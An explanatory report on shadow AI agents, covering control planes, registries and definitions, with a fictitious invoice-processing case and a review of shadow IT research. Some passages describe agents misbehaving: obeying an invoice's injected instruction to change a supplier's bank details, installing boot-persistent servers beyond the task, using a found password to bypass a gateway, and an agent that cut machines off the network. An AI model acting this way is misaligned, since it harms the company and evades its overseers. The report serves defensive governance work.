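# Shadow agents and shadow infrastructure: finding AI systems that run outside registration and control

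## AI agents and the systems that register and control them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a program that reads a company's incoming mail and opens support tickets. Because agents act on real accounts and data, some organisations now give them identities, enter them in a registry and enforce rules on what they may do. The systems that do this make up the organisation's control plane. A shadow agent is an agent that works inside the organisation but outside its control plane.

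### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps a program around the model. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a database query, a file editor or a command line. The model replies with text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by these components (a route to a model, a loop, and tools) and points out that the definition covers a script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial product. The definition excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, because nothing changes outside the conversation until a person acts on the answer.

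The model usually runs on someone else's computers. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer an application programming interface (API), an address where programs send requests and get replies. Cloud platforms resell many of the same models under their own addresses, and aggregators such as OpenRouter put hundreds of models from different providers behind one API. An agent can also use a relay, a service that passes its requests to a provider under another network address, so the company's network logs contain the relay's address instead of the provider's. The model can also run on the same machine as the agent. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run freely downloadable models on an ordinary laptop, and the agent's requests to the model never cross the outside network. Canale and Soulis note that with most agents, a user can switch between these routes by changing a single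 setting.

An agent's tools can be part of its own code or come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools or data, such as access to a calendar or a customer database. Some MCP servers run remotely. Others are small programs that the agent starts on the user's laptop, where they have all the permissions of that user's account. Agents increasingly use tools that take actions rather than look things up. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage in little more than a year.

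### Keys and grants

The simplest way for a model provider or an MCP server to decide which requests to accept is to use an API key, a long secret string that the provider issues to a customer. The agent attaches the key to every request, and the provider checks it and bills the customer's account. Anyone who copies the key can make requests on the same account. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an API key does not prove identity and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

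OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant a program some of her permissions without giving it her password. She logs in at an authorization server, reviews the permissions the program would get, such as reading her mailbox, and agrees. The server then issues a token, a credential that the program sends with its requests. In the version that MCP uses, the token is short-lived and works for only one MCP server, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains.

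Grants are narrower than keys but still fairly broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that a permission called "email.send" allows a program to send email without limiting the recipients or the task. Not every Model Context Protocol (MCP) server requires a token. The specification makes authorization optional, and a server that runs locally takes its credentials from the settings on the user's machine.

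### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

Keys and tokens show that a program is allowed access, but control planes use four standard cryptographic tools to identify which program it is.

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have identical copies of a model or configuration.

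A digital signature shows who vouches for a file and whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a named entity, such as a company, server or agent. It normally has an expiry date.

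Attestation is signed evidence, checked by another party, of what software a machine is running. Typically the machine hashes the programs it has loaded, a tamper-resistant chip signs the hashes, and a verifier compares them with a list of approved values. Some systems check other properties of a running program instead. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one of these, SPIRE, which issues a short-lived certificate to a program only after these checks. The paper stresses that the certificate identifies the process but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

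These tools let a company bind an agent's identity to one model and one configuration, so that it can notice a substitution. They do not help with an agent that never had an identity.

### The three parts of a control plane

The identity system gives each agent its own account and credentials. It records which credentials each agent holds and who is responsible for that agent. It can refuse an agent's login, and an agent that cannot get a token cannot use any service that requires one.

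Microsoft has made one such system, Entra Agent ID, generally available. Each agent has a primary account and can have a second, linked user account for systems that accept only user accounts. A company can create many agents from one template, called a blueprint, which holds the credentials. When an agent needs to act, Microsoft's login service uses the blueprint's credentials to issue an access token. An administrator can disable the blueprint, which according to Microsoft shuts down every agent made from it.

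**The registry** is the authoritative list of approved agents, with an owner, a purpose and permissions for each. Surapani and colleagues propose that it also record the model, the data sources, whether the agent may create other agents, and when a human must approve an action. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) models its registry on those programmers already use to share software, and proposes signed entries with a dated history of every status change.

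On its own, a registry can do little more than reject an application or hide an agent from people and other agents who search the list. Whether the agent then stops depends on what the company has connected to the registry. In Microsoft's products, according to the security company Semperis, blocking an agent in the registry stops people from installing or running it from the Microsoft 365 applications that support this control, while disabling the agent's identity cuts off its tokens. If an administrator disables only the identity, the agent stays on the list, so users can still find it and try to start it, but the attempt should fail at login.

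**Enforced permissions.** The last part is the set of checks between an agent and the resources it tries to use. These checks record individual requests and can refuse one action while allowing the next. Security engineers aim for complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected resource to pass a check that cannot be skipped. Surapani and colleagues apply this requirement to each tool call, treating the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the system must then allow or refuse.

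*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists four places where an organisation can carry out such a decision: the network, the identity system, the endpoint (the laptop or server where the agent runs) and the data. For instance, a firewall can drop a connection, or a database can return fewer rows. For MCP traffic, the natural place is a gateway, a server through which all tool calls must pass. A July 2026 revision of the protocol made gateways easier to build by requiring network requests to carry the method and name of the call in a header. A gateway can therefore sort and count calls without parsing the full message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

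Few organisations have all of this in place. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials that belong to people. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose OAuth, SPIFFE (the standard behind SPIRE) and several other existing standards as candidates, and ask companies what information an agent's identity should contain. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, still lists its status as soliciting comments.

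### An approved agent: invoices at Calder Freight

Calder Freight is a fictitious haulage company that receives about 3,000 supplier invoices a month. Its finance manager wants an agent that reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment for a clerk to release.

She begins by filling out a request form with the business purpose, the data involved, the tools the agent needs and the name of an owner. She names herself as the owner and requests three tools, one to read the invoice mailbox, one to look up purchase orders and one to create draft payments. The security team rates the risk as moderate, mainly because money is involved, and decides that the company will log every tool call.

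The team then registers the agent as a draft. The entry contains an identifier, the owner, the model version, a hash of the configuration, the three tools and a review date. Calder follows the scheme in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026), in which an agent moves from draft to approved to published, and later to deprecated and retired. Each move requires evidence. To leave the draft stage, an agent must, among other things, score at least 0.90 each on correctness and on choosing the right tools. A person must sign off before it goes into production. Kang and Wang tested the scheme on six agents, with 15 single-question test cases and 9 longer conversations. This is enough to show that the mechanism runs, but not that the thresholds are right. Calder also runs its own test on 500 old invoices.

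Next, the agent needs credentials, but it must already have one to request others. Surapani and colleagues solve this by separating the identity a program starts with from the authority to do anything. At Calder, the server that hosts the agent first attests to the software it is running. The identity system checks the evidence and issues a certificate that lasts an hour. The agent can only exchange this certificate for tokens, one for each tool, and each token expires within minutes. The certificate itself gives no access to invoices. The API key for the model provider stays in Calder's gateway, so the agent never holds it.

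The agent works for some months, and the gateway logs its activity. Then an invoice arrives with small print instructing the reader to update the supplier's bank details. The model treats this as part of its task and proposes the change. The gateway blocks it because the agent's entry doesn't list a tool for editing supplier records, and the finance manager receives an alert with the agent's identifier and the invoice number.

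When the finance team later wants the agent to read supplier contracts, the security team reviews it again, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, because a new tool widens what an agent can do even if its code stays the same. The company also repeats the original tests every 90 days. When the finance manager takes another job, her deputy becomes the agent's owner. Microsoft offers an automatic transfer of this kind so that agents are not left without an owner. The records still need careful interpretation. Microsoft's activity logs, for example, list requests from agent identities as requests from applications, so an investigator has to combine them with the login records to tell the two apart.

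After two years, Calder buys accounting software that processes invoices itself. The security team marks the agent as deprecated and gives other departments 30 days to stop relying on it. The team then disables the agent's identity, lets its last certificate expire and marks it as retired. The entry stays in the registry because an auditor may later ask who drafted a particular payment.

### The analyst's script

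An analyst who sits two desks from the finance manager handles billing disputes and spends her mornings checking whether suppliers have charged the agreed rates. She writes a forty-line Python script to do this for her. The script sends the text of each disputed invoice to a language model and gives the model three functions: search her mailbox, look up a record in the accounting system, and run a command on her laptop. She included the last so that the model could convert scanned documents into text. The script runs whichever function the model picks, returns the result, and repeats this until the model has finished, then writes the model's findings to a spreadsheet. She schedules the script for seven o'clock every weekday.

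The script is an agent by the definition above, because it has a model, a loop and tools. Its work overlaps a good deal with the approved agent's. But she never filled in a form, and she did not need new credentials from anyone at Calder. The script uses her own login for the mailbox and the accounting system. She opened a personal account with a model provider and pasted the API key into the third line of the script.

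Canale and Soulis use the term "builder" for a developer or analyst who writes her own agent without trying to hide it. Her agent has no product name, installer or signature. The agent's use of her login matters just as much. NIST warns that an agent running locally under a user's account can impersonate that user and act with all of her access, and that such agents make it hard to keep a central record of identities.

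The control plane at Calder works as designed. The identity system issues tokens to the analyst, who is entitled to them. The accounting system checks each request against her permissions and allows it. Its log shows that she opened 60 supplier records early in the morning. Her job includes correcting suppliers' details, so her login can edit them. If the invoice with the small print arrives in her mailbox and the model again proposes to change the bank account, the accounting system will accept the change and record it under her name.

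## What counts as a shadow agent and as shadow infrastructure

The analyst's script at Calder Freight is one of the clearest cases of a shadow agent. Nobody approved it, it isn't in the registry, and the control plane cannot distinguish its actions from hers. Many other cases are less clear, and people who write about shadow agents define the term differently. A company's count of its shadow agents will therefore depend on whose definition it uses.

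### Published definitions

Surapani and colleagues define a shadow agent as a workflow, assistant, script or other automation that can call tools but is "not registered, owned, or governed" by the organisation. Because the definition requires the ability to call tools, it includes a forty-line script that can do so but not an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot. It is unclear whether an agent must be unregistered, unowned and ungoverned to qualify, or whether any one of these is enough. This matters, for example, when an agent has a registry entry but no owner.

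Shadow AI is a wider term. *From Shadow IT to Shadow AI* (Silic, Silic and Kind-Trüller, 2025), as quoted by Canale and Soulis, defines it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". IBM's explainer *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath) similarly defines it as employees' use of AI tools without the IT department's formal approval or oversight. Both definitions cover chatbots and scripts, so they don't distinguish leaking text from running a program that takes actions. Because they describe what people do, they also fit poorly when nobody in the company has done anything, such as when a supplier adds an AI feature overnight.

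Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications services for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. In their definition, shadow AI arises when AI handles data partly or wholly outside an "assurance boundary". This boundary consists of the systems, processes and controls, such as logging and access control, that keep data flows and decisions observable and auditable. The word "partly" lets the definition cover approved software in which a vendor has switched on a feature that nobody assessed.

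The study's threat model leaves out autonomous agents in production or control systems, and the interviewees reported no shadow agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, because most of the interviewees were executives and senior managers describing what they had noticed. One interviewee said that staff had been "spinning up their own RAG models", which are programs that look up documents and pass them to a language model, and that the organisation learned of them only when the staff wanted to share them.

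*Shadow Agent*, a glossary entry from NHIMG, a security industry group that works on non-human identities, defines a shadow agent as one that someone deployed without formal registration, identity governance or security oversight. According to the entry, such an agent differs from ordinary hidden software because it holds credentials and can act. The entry's examples extend the definition to a customer support agent that can send messages but has no owner to review what it does, and to a marketing agent that a local team cloned, which left the company with duplicate identities and inconsistent permissions. NHIMG also warns about teams that register an application but never record the agent's credentials and tools, so by its account an agent can be partly documented and still be a shadow agent.

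Some writers define shadow agents as those that the people responsible for security don't know about. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow AI as systems that reach production without the knowledge or formal approval of the people responsible for security and compliance. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports on agents that security or IT staff "did not previously know about". If knowledge were the only test, an agent would stop being a shadow agent as soon as someone found it, even if nothing else about it had changed.

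The table below applies five of these definitions to four cases.

| Definition | The analyst's script | An employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot | A vendor's update adds an agent to approved software | An approved agent has no owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surapani and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, until the company registers it | Depends on how one reads "or" |
| Silic and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since no employee broke a rule | No |
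| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | Yes by the definition, but their threat model covers only interactive use | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody can audit it |
| NHIMG | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody reviewed it | Yes |
| Bandara and colleagues | Doubtful, since it runs on a laptop and not in production | No | Yes, if security staff did not know or approve | No |

### Five things an agent can lack

Much of the disagreement comes from treating five different conditions as one. An agent may lack its own identity, a registry entry, an owner, approval, or enforced permissions. It can lack any one of these while having most of the others.

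An agent can lack its own identity without being a shadow agent. Most organisations still run approved agents on shared API keys or people's credentials, so a definition based on identity alone would include those agents too and be of little use.

An agent can also have a registry entry without approval. Microsoft automatically registers the agents it builds and those that customers build with its Copilot Studio tool. The system that Bandara and colleagues propose reads the logs that developers' monitoring tools already produce and registers any undocumented AI system it finds there. These automatic entries are useful, but they don't show that anyone decided the agent should run. Conversely, a manager sometimes approves an agent by email and nobody registers it.

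A company can also approve a whole class of agents in advance. It might let staff build whatever they like with a given tool, provided the agent only reads the builder's own mail and calendar. An automatic entry is then a fair record of approval for any agent within those limits.

A registered agent may still lack an owner. The support agent in NHIMG's example could have an identity, a registry entry and an approval, but nobody who checks on it when its instructions or the work around it change. Permissions may also be recorded but not enforced. A registry entry can list three permitted tools while the agent holds an API key that works for thirty. The list restricts the agent only if a gateway or the receiving service refuses calls to the other twenty-seven.

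A shadow agent, as defined at the start, works without being registered in and governed by the control plane. To count as registered and governed, an agent must have an entry that someone with authority approved, individually or as one of a class, and the control plane must be able to cut off its access. An agent that fails either test is a shadow agent. An agent that passes both but has no owner, or shares a key with other programs, is a registered agent with a problem. The company can find that problem by reading its own records, but it has to look elsewhere to find the analyst's script.

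An agent can therefore be known and still be a shadow agent. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, has a page called Shadow AI that shows administrators which Windows devices run OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can also use the page to apply policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw. Until administrators approve or block the agents, the agents keep running with the same access as before.

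### Shadow agents are relative to a control plane

Whether an agent counts as a shadow agent also depends on which registries the company includes in its control plane, which can't be determined from the agent's code. In Microsoft's Agent 365, each agent gets its own Entra Agent ID. Suppose Calder's warehouse team runs an agent on a different cloud platform with its own registry, where the agent has an owner and strict limits. Agent 365 has no record of this agent, so it is a shadow agent unless Calder counts the second registry as part of its control plane.

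Registration can lapse without any change to the agent. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* told administrators that support for an older registration interface would end on June 15, 2026, and that agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless they were registered again. If a company moved its registry from one spreadsheet to another without such a cutoff, an agent left off the new list would keep running and become a shadow agent.

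Company boundaries raise the same question. One of Calder's suppliers might use an agent to upload invoices to Calder's portal. The supplier has registered the agent, but Calder doesn't know about it. Surapani and colleagues describe workflows that span a user in one organisation, a platform run by another, and a third party's tool server. The service that receives the final request may trust the platform without identifying the person behind the request. The supplier's agent is a shadow agent relative to Calder's control plane, even though nobody at the supplier has done anything wrong and Calder may be content to treat it like any other visitor to the portal. An agent that the analyst runs at home to plan her holidays is not a shadow agent at Calder, because it touches none of the company's systems or data.

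When a company reports that it has no shadow agents, then, it is worth asking which registry it compared them with.

### Hard cases

Suppose Calder has approved a coding assistant and one of its developers runs the same program under a subscription that he pays for himself. This is a shadow agent. Calder approved a particular arrangement, with a company account, company logs and a contract that covers the data, and the developer has kept only the software. Personal accounts sit outside the company's single sign-on, its identity governance and its audit logs, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* points out. The account itself can't read the company's systems, but the agent can work on anything that the developer has already copied to his laptop. One could object that the risk is small if the program is identical. That may be true of how the program behaves, but Calder can't close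 the account, and it would struggle to find out afterwards what the agent had done. (If the developer only asks a chatbot questions through his own account, that is shadow AI but not a shadow agent, because nothing acts.)

Vendor updates are harder to classify. Several people whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed complained about them. One said that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on", and another said that the mention of AI in an upgrade might be in small print. A new feature that only summarises a document when a user clicks a button is AI that the company has not assessed, but it is not an agent. If the feature can choose to send messages or change records, it is an agent that nobody at the company approved, because the earlier approval covered the software as it was before the update.

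This feature is a shadow agent even though no employee installed it, because it can work on company data without an approved entry until someone notices it. There is a reasonable case against the label. The company has a contract with the vendor and an administrator for the product, and it can often switch the feature off, so much of a control plane is already in place. These are reasons to expect a quick fix once someone has noticed the feature.

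Developers often have one agent split a task among several others, known as sub-agents. A sub-agent that runs for forty seconds does not need its own registry entry, as long as the parent agent's entry records whether the parent may create sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should shrink each time an agent delegates work, so that a sub-agent asked to summarise a document does not inherit its parent's right to edit it.

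A sub-agent under those conditions counts as part of its registered parent, as long as its requests pass the same checks and the logs lead back to the parent. It becomes a shadow agent if it escapes those checks. That could happen if the parent gives it a key that works outside the gateway, if the parent starts it on a machine that the control plane doesn't reach, or if it keeps running after the company has shut the parent down. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents can bring their own hidden prompts, separate memories and credentials, which make this more likely.

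An agent whose owner has left the company is not a shadow agent, because its entry and credentials are still in the control plane. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators assign a new owner from the registry. But if someone deletes the entry along with the departed owner's other records while the agent's API key still works, it becomes a shadow agent. One reason to keep suspended and retired agents on record, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, is so that nobody confuses deleting an entry with revoking access.

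By contrast, if the analyst resigned, her script would lose access to the mailbox and the accounting system once Calder closed her account, because it uses her login for both. If she had used a key that her whole team shared, the script could have run for years without anyone knowing. The Cloud Security Alliance says that an agent nobody formally onboarded is unlikely to be formally retired.

Suppose somebody has replaced the invoice agent's model, but its entry still names the old one. Surapani and colleagues list a model change among the events that should trigger revocation. The agent is better described as a registered agent whose approval has lapsed than as a shadow agent, because the company still knows where it is, its permissions still apply, and the control plane can suspend it until someone has tested the new model.

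If someone replaces a registered agent's model, instructions and tools and keeps only its credentials, the result is a shadow agent, because a different agent is now using the registered agent's identity. No sharp line separates a modified agent from a new one, but a company can reasonably ask whether its earlier tests and review are still informative about the program running now.

The remaining case is a registered agent that exceeds its permissions. When the invoice agent tried to change a supplier's bank details, Calder's gateway blocked it, as governance should. If the gateway had allowed the change because someone had set the permissions too broadly, Calder would have had a misbehaving registered agent and a bad configuration. An agent can also do something nobody intended while staying within its permissions. One organisation in the Australian study described AI analysis that revealed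 a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count such unassessed uses as shadow AI. These uses don't make the tool a shadow agent, since the company has approved it and can turn it off.

A registered agent might find a password in a file and use it to bypass the gateway and reach a system directly. The agent is still registered, but the password and the route it opens are outside the control plane, so they count as shadow infrastructure.

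### Compromised agents are a different problem

Writers often group shadow agents with registered agents that attackers have taken over. In *The Shadow Agent Crisis*, Gupta defines a shadow agent as "an identity with credentials, doing things on its own". His example is Microsoft's Copilot, which an attacker exploited, though he says it was sanctioned and licensed. His definition would also cover Calder's invoice agent, even when it works as intended, and almost every other agent that has its own credentials.

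Misbehaving registered agents and shadow agents call for different work. When a registered agent misbehaves or falls under an attacker's influence, the company can call its owner, check a log of what happened and revoke its credentials, but noticing that something is wrong is difficult. With a shadow agent, the company has to learn that it exists before it can do any of this. A shadow agent may also never misbehave, and the analyst's script may well check rates correctly every morning for two years.

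An agent can be in both groups, or move between them. If an attacker copies a token from Calder's invoice agent and gives it to his own agent, that agent's requests reach the control plane under a registered identity. The attacker's agent was never registered, so it is a shadow agent by the definition used here. Most of the literature deals with ordinary users rather than attackers. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues assume an insider who is curious or wants to be productive, and Canale and Soulis design their detector for employees who are not hiding anything. Their findings may not apply to people who are trying to hide what they do.

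### Kinds of shadow infrastructure

Agents need a source for their model, a source for their tools, and credentials for both. Shadow infrastructure is the part of this that lies outside the control plane. It deserves its own name because it can outlast the agent that first used it, several agents can share it, and registered agents can use it too. Canale and Soulis's taxonomy of what they find on company machines has nine classes. One covers software that serves agents, such as MCP servers, self-hosted relays and automated browsers, and another includes local model servers.

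MCP servers are probably the most common kind of shadow infrastructure on developers' machines. An MCP server that doesn't contain a model is not an agent, but it extends what every agent connected to it can do. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of nearly 10,000 developer environments by Snyk, a security company, which found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed and that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. The 50.8% counts developers with any MCP server, whether or not it was approved.

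A registered agent becomes harder to govern when it uses an unregistered MCP server. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool server can expand what an agent can do just by changing the descriptions of its tools. Calder could therefore have a good registry entry for an agent and still not know what the agent could do.

Some companies rent relays as a service. Others run the software themselves, and LiteLLM is a common choice. Whether a relay counts as shadow infrastructure depends on who runs it and whether the company's rules apply there. The software alone isn't enough to decide this, since Calder's own gateway does the same basic job for the invoice agent. With an unapproved relay, the text of every request passes through a machine that the company may know nothing about. If someone changes a registered agent's settings to use such a relay, the agent keeps its registration, but the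 company can no longer be sure which model is answering.

A local model server, such as Ollama on an analyst's laptop, keeps text on the machine, so it may look like the safest kind of shadow infrastructure. It also leaves the company the least evidence to find, because there is no provider's bill and no outside traffic. A local server normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. But if a user changes a setting to share it with a colleague, and the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet may be able to send it requests.

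Researchers can look for these exposed servers from outside by scanning public internet addresses. The scanner tries the port that the software normally uses and requests a list of models from any server that responds. This gives a count of addresses, but doesn't show how many organisations or agents are behind them. The scan misses every server behind a firewall, which is where office laptops usually are. It also can't show whether the owner approved the server. A hobbyist's machine at home and a forgotten one at a haulage company can look the same to the scanner, so these scans are better evidence about careless configuration than about shadow infrastructure in companies.

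Cloud accounts include more than the analyst's personal account with a model provider. The catalogue of network addresses that Canale and Soulis compiled for their detector also lists services that rent out sandboxes where an agent can run code, browsers that an agent can control, and ready-made MCP servers. An employee with a credit card can use such services to run an entire agent on other people's computers. The agent can still work on company data if she gives it access to her mailbox or uploads the files herself.

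Stray credentials are the last kind. One of NHIMG's examples is a developer who adds an agent to the company's software build and release system and leaves long-lived API keys there. The keys keep working until someone revokes them, whether or not the agent still exists, and the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from another program that has a copy. OAuth grants can also remain active after an employee connects an agent to her mailbox, stops using it and forgets to withdraw the permission.

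A service account can appear in a company's identity system, with a name and an expiry date, even though nobody at the company knows that an agent is using it. In one of NHIMG's examples, a security team discovered such an account from its logs after the agent had already replaced passwords and cut machines off from the network, using permissions that nobody had formally approved.

### Infrastructure that agents create

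Agents, as well as people, can install shadow infrastructure. Canale and Soulis include the agent itself as an actor in their threat model, alongside the employee who installs a tool and the builder who writes one. With its user's privileges, an agent can install packages, start MCP servers, write and schedule scripts, and change the settings of other tools. It may do this as a sensible step in a task, and the person who set the task may not know that anything is left over when it ends.

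Canale and Soulis sort shadow IT into orders. A tool that an employee adopts is first-order, and whatever an agent creates is second-order. Some of these creations are agents too, such as a scheduled script that calls a model, and anything they produce is third-order. The distinction matters because a person takes part in every first-order addition, but third-order additions can occur without anyone's involvement. Canale and Soulis say they know of no measurement of the rate at which such creations produce more of their kind, and they call this part of their argument plausible but unmeasured.

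Registries are poorly suited to tracking things that agents create, because a person normally has to fill in the form. The fuller entries that Surapani and colleagues propose would let a company see in advance which of its registered agents can build things. They would not cover the analyst's script, which has a tool for running commands but no registry entry. If the usual program failed to convert a scanned invoice, the model could install another converter, write a small MCP server around it and schedule the server to start when the laptop boots. The server would still be there after the analyst deleted her script, and she might never have known that it existed.

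## How far the comparison with shadow IT holds

Companies had unapproved technology, usually called shadow IT, long before they had agents. *Shadow IT* (Silic and Back, 2014) defines it as any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside the organisation without formal approval from the IT department. A shadow agent on a company laptop fits this definition, so a security team might reasonably start with the methods it already uses against shadow IT. Whether those methods will work depends on how well they worked on earlier unapproved tools and how closely agents resemble those tools.

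### What researchers know about shadow IT

Most shadow IT is mundane. Silic and Back analysed a database of such software and found that the most used kinds were content apps, utility tools and "greynet" programs, such as messaging and file-sharing tools that users install for themselves. *Shadow IT* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020), a review of 77 papers, reports that spreadsheets are the most common kind of application that users build themselves, and that they often contain errors. Shadow IT usually starts as a small fix for a daily task, but a whole organisation can come to depend on it. Some researchers count every program that an employee writes for her own work as shadow IT, while others exclude programs that the organisation officially supports.

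*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 papers on the causes and consequences of shadow IT. Shortcomings in the official systems and a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business are the most frequently mentioned causes, each appearing in 41% of the papers. A poor fit can mean that IT staff don't understand the work, or that their rules demand extensive paperwork even for a small pilot project. Employees' wish to do their jobs better, or the example of their colleagues, appears in 30% of the papers, the slowness of the IT department in 21%, and the hope of saving money in 19%. These percentages measure how often researchers mention each cause, which may differ from how often it leads to shadow IT.

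Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees who violate IT standards don't know they are doing so. Others break the rules knowingly. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) summarises corporate studies in which employees distrusted IT staff or kept using unapproved tools despite seeing the risks. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes motives shifting from convenience to keeping the business running, and then to improving how it runs.

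Shadow IT has benefits. A third of the papers that Klotz and colleagues reviewed mention higher productivity, the same share that mention security and privacy risks, and a quarter mention innovation. In one case, employees built a web platform that let sales representatives and engineers produce construction drawings, schedule orders and calculate prices. People tend to weigh the benefits and risks according to their own jobs. In one study, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them. Klotz and colleagues conclude that companies should usually permit shadow IT in a controlled way, with stricter rules for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

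Researchers often repeat that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have. Canale and Soulis present this as a conclusion of the 107-paper review by Klotz and colleagues. Klotz and colleagues state it in their introduction, citing a 2015 news article, and did not test it in the review. TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), which has the same title as the article they cite, attributes the claim to a study by Cisco, a network equipment maker.

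Cisco monitored the networks of large customers from January 2013 to July 2015. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, but the true number was 730. By January 2016, the average had risen to 1,220, according to Cisco's *You Can't Manage What You Can't See* (2016), a press release for a new product that discovers and monitors such services. CIO Dive noted at the time that Andras Cser of Forrester Research disagreed and put his own average estimates of shadow IT closer to 30% to 40%.

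IT departments probably underestimate shadow IT, since they can't list what they haven't seen, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The figures come from a company that was selling a remedy, cover only its own customers, and depend on what its software counts as a service. A count of services also treats a tool that one person tried once the same as one that holds the whole customer list.

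The academic literature is more useful for understanding how shadow IT arises than for estimating how much of it there is or whether a particular remedy reduces it. Most of the 107 papers are qualitative, and interviews are the most common source of data. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, which also covers 107 papers, reports that 55 of them were not based on any reference theory.

### What became of 27 shadow systems

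Klotz and colleagues use the term shadow IT only for systems that the IT department doesn't know about. They use business-managed IT for systems that another part of the company runs with the department's knowledge. They make this distinction because discovery gives the company new options. Before discovery, it can set general policies, train its staff and look for hidden systems. Afterwards, it can judge how critical a particular system is, decide whether to keep it, and assign responsibility for it. By contrast, a shadow agent, as defined earlier, remains one after discovery until the company registers and governs it.

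Canale and Soulis cite a study that traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after discovery. The researchers conducted interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, with people who had built, used or overseen the systems at companies headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. The companies replaced 11 of the systems with new ones, shut down 4 without a replacement, and kept 12. The business unit stayed in charge of 8 of the systems that were kept, and the IT department took over the other 4.

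Nearly all the systems that companies dropped had both technical and social problems. For example, a recycling firm's truck-routing software ran on an outdated platform, and its developer had gone bankrupt. The firm dropped the software without replacing it because it had a larger software project coming and did not consider routing important enough. Systems with many users were harder to remove, and companies dropped only two of the eight large ones.

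When a system worked well, the company's policies and the strength of its IT department helped determine who ended up running it. A bank with strict IT policies moved a market data system to the IT department. A reinsurance company with looser policies and a weak IT department left a disaster simulation with the unit that had built it. Trust also mattered, especially when a company wanted to replace a system. At an IT services firm, the employee who had programmed a chaotic planning database helped create the replacement and took ownership of the new system, which made him willing to share what he knew.

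The study is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. For most of the systems, the researchers relied on one person's account, and they could only study systems that people were willing to discuss.

Calder Freight would have similar options if it found the analyst's script. It could switch the script off, extend the approved invoice agent to check rates too, move the script to a server the IT department runs, or register it with the analyst as its owner. Judging by the 27 systems, the choice should depend on how well the script works, how many people rely on it and whether the analyst will help. An MCP server that the script's model set up by itself would be harder to deal with, because nobody at Calder chose it and there may be no one to ask what it does or what would break without it.

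### The argument from analogy

The case for treating shadow agents as shadow IT is roughly that employees adopt or build them for the same reasons they adopted other unapproved tools, the IT department misses them for the same reasons, and they expose the company to the same risks. On this view, the measures companies use against shadow IT, such as policies, training, monitoring and better official tools, should also work against shadow agents.

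The claim about causes fits the analyst well. She wanted to do her job faster, the official tools didn't check rates, and she could avoid the request form by writing the script herself. Canale and Soulis expect most unapproved agents to come from people who also want to be productive and often don't know that a policy exists. But they assume this in their threat model, based on the shadow IT literature, and did not interview people who run unapproved agents. Surveys show that many employees use AI against their employers' rules, but much of that use is pasting text into chatbots.

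Some shadow agents also aren't set up by employees, so remedies that address employees' reasons for breaking the rules don't prevent them. A quicker IT department might have persuaded the analyst to use the official process, but it would not have stopped a vendor from adding an agent to software that Calder already uses, or an agent from creating another agent mid-task.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues contrast traditional shadow IT, which companies could eventually inventory as technical assets, with shadow AI, which often takes the form of prompts, uploaded documents and features inside other software. This contrast applies better to chatbots than to agents. The analyst's script is a file on her laptop with a schedule and an API key, and Calder could inventory all three if it knew about them.

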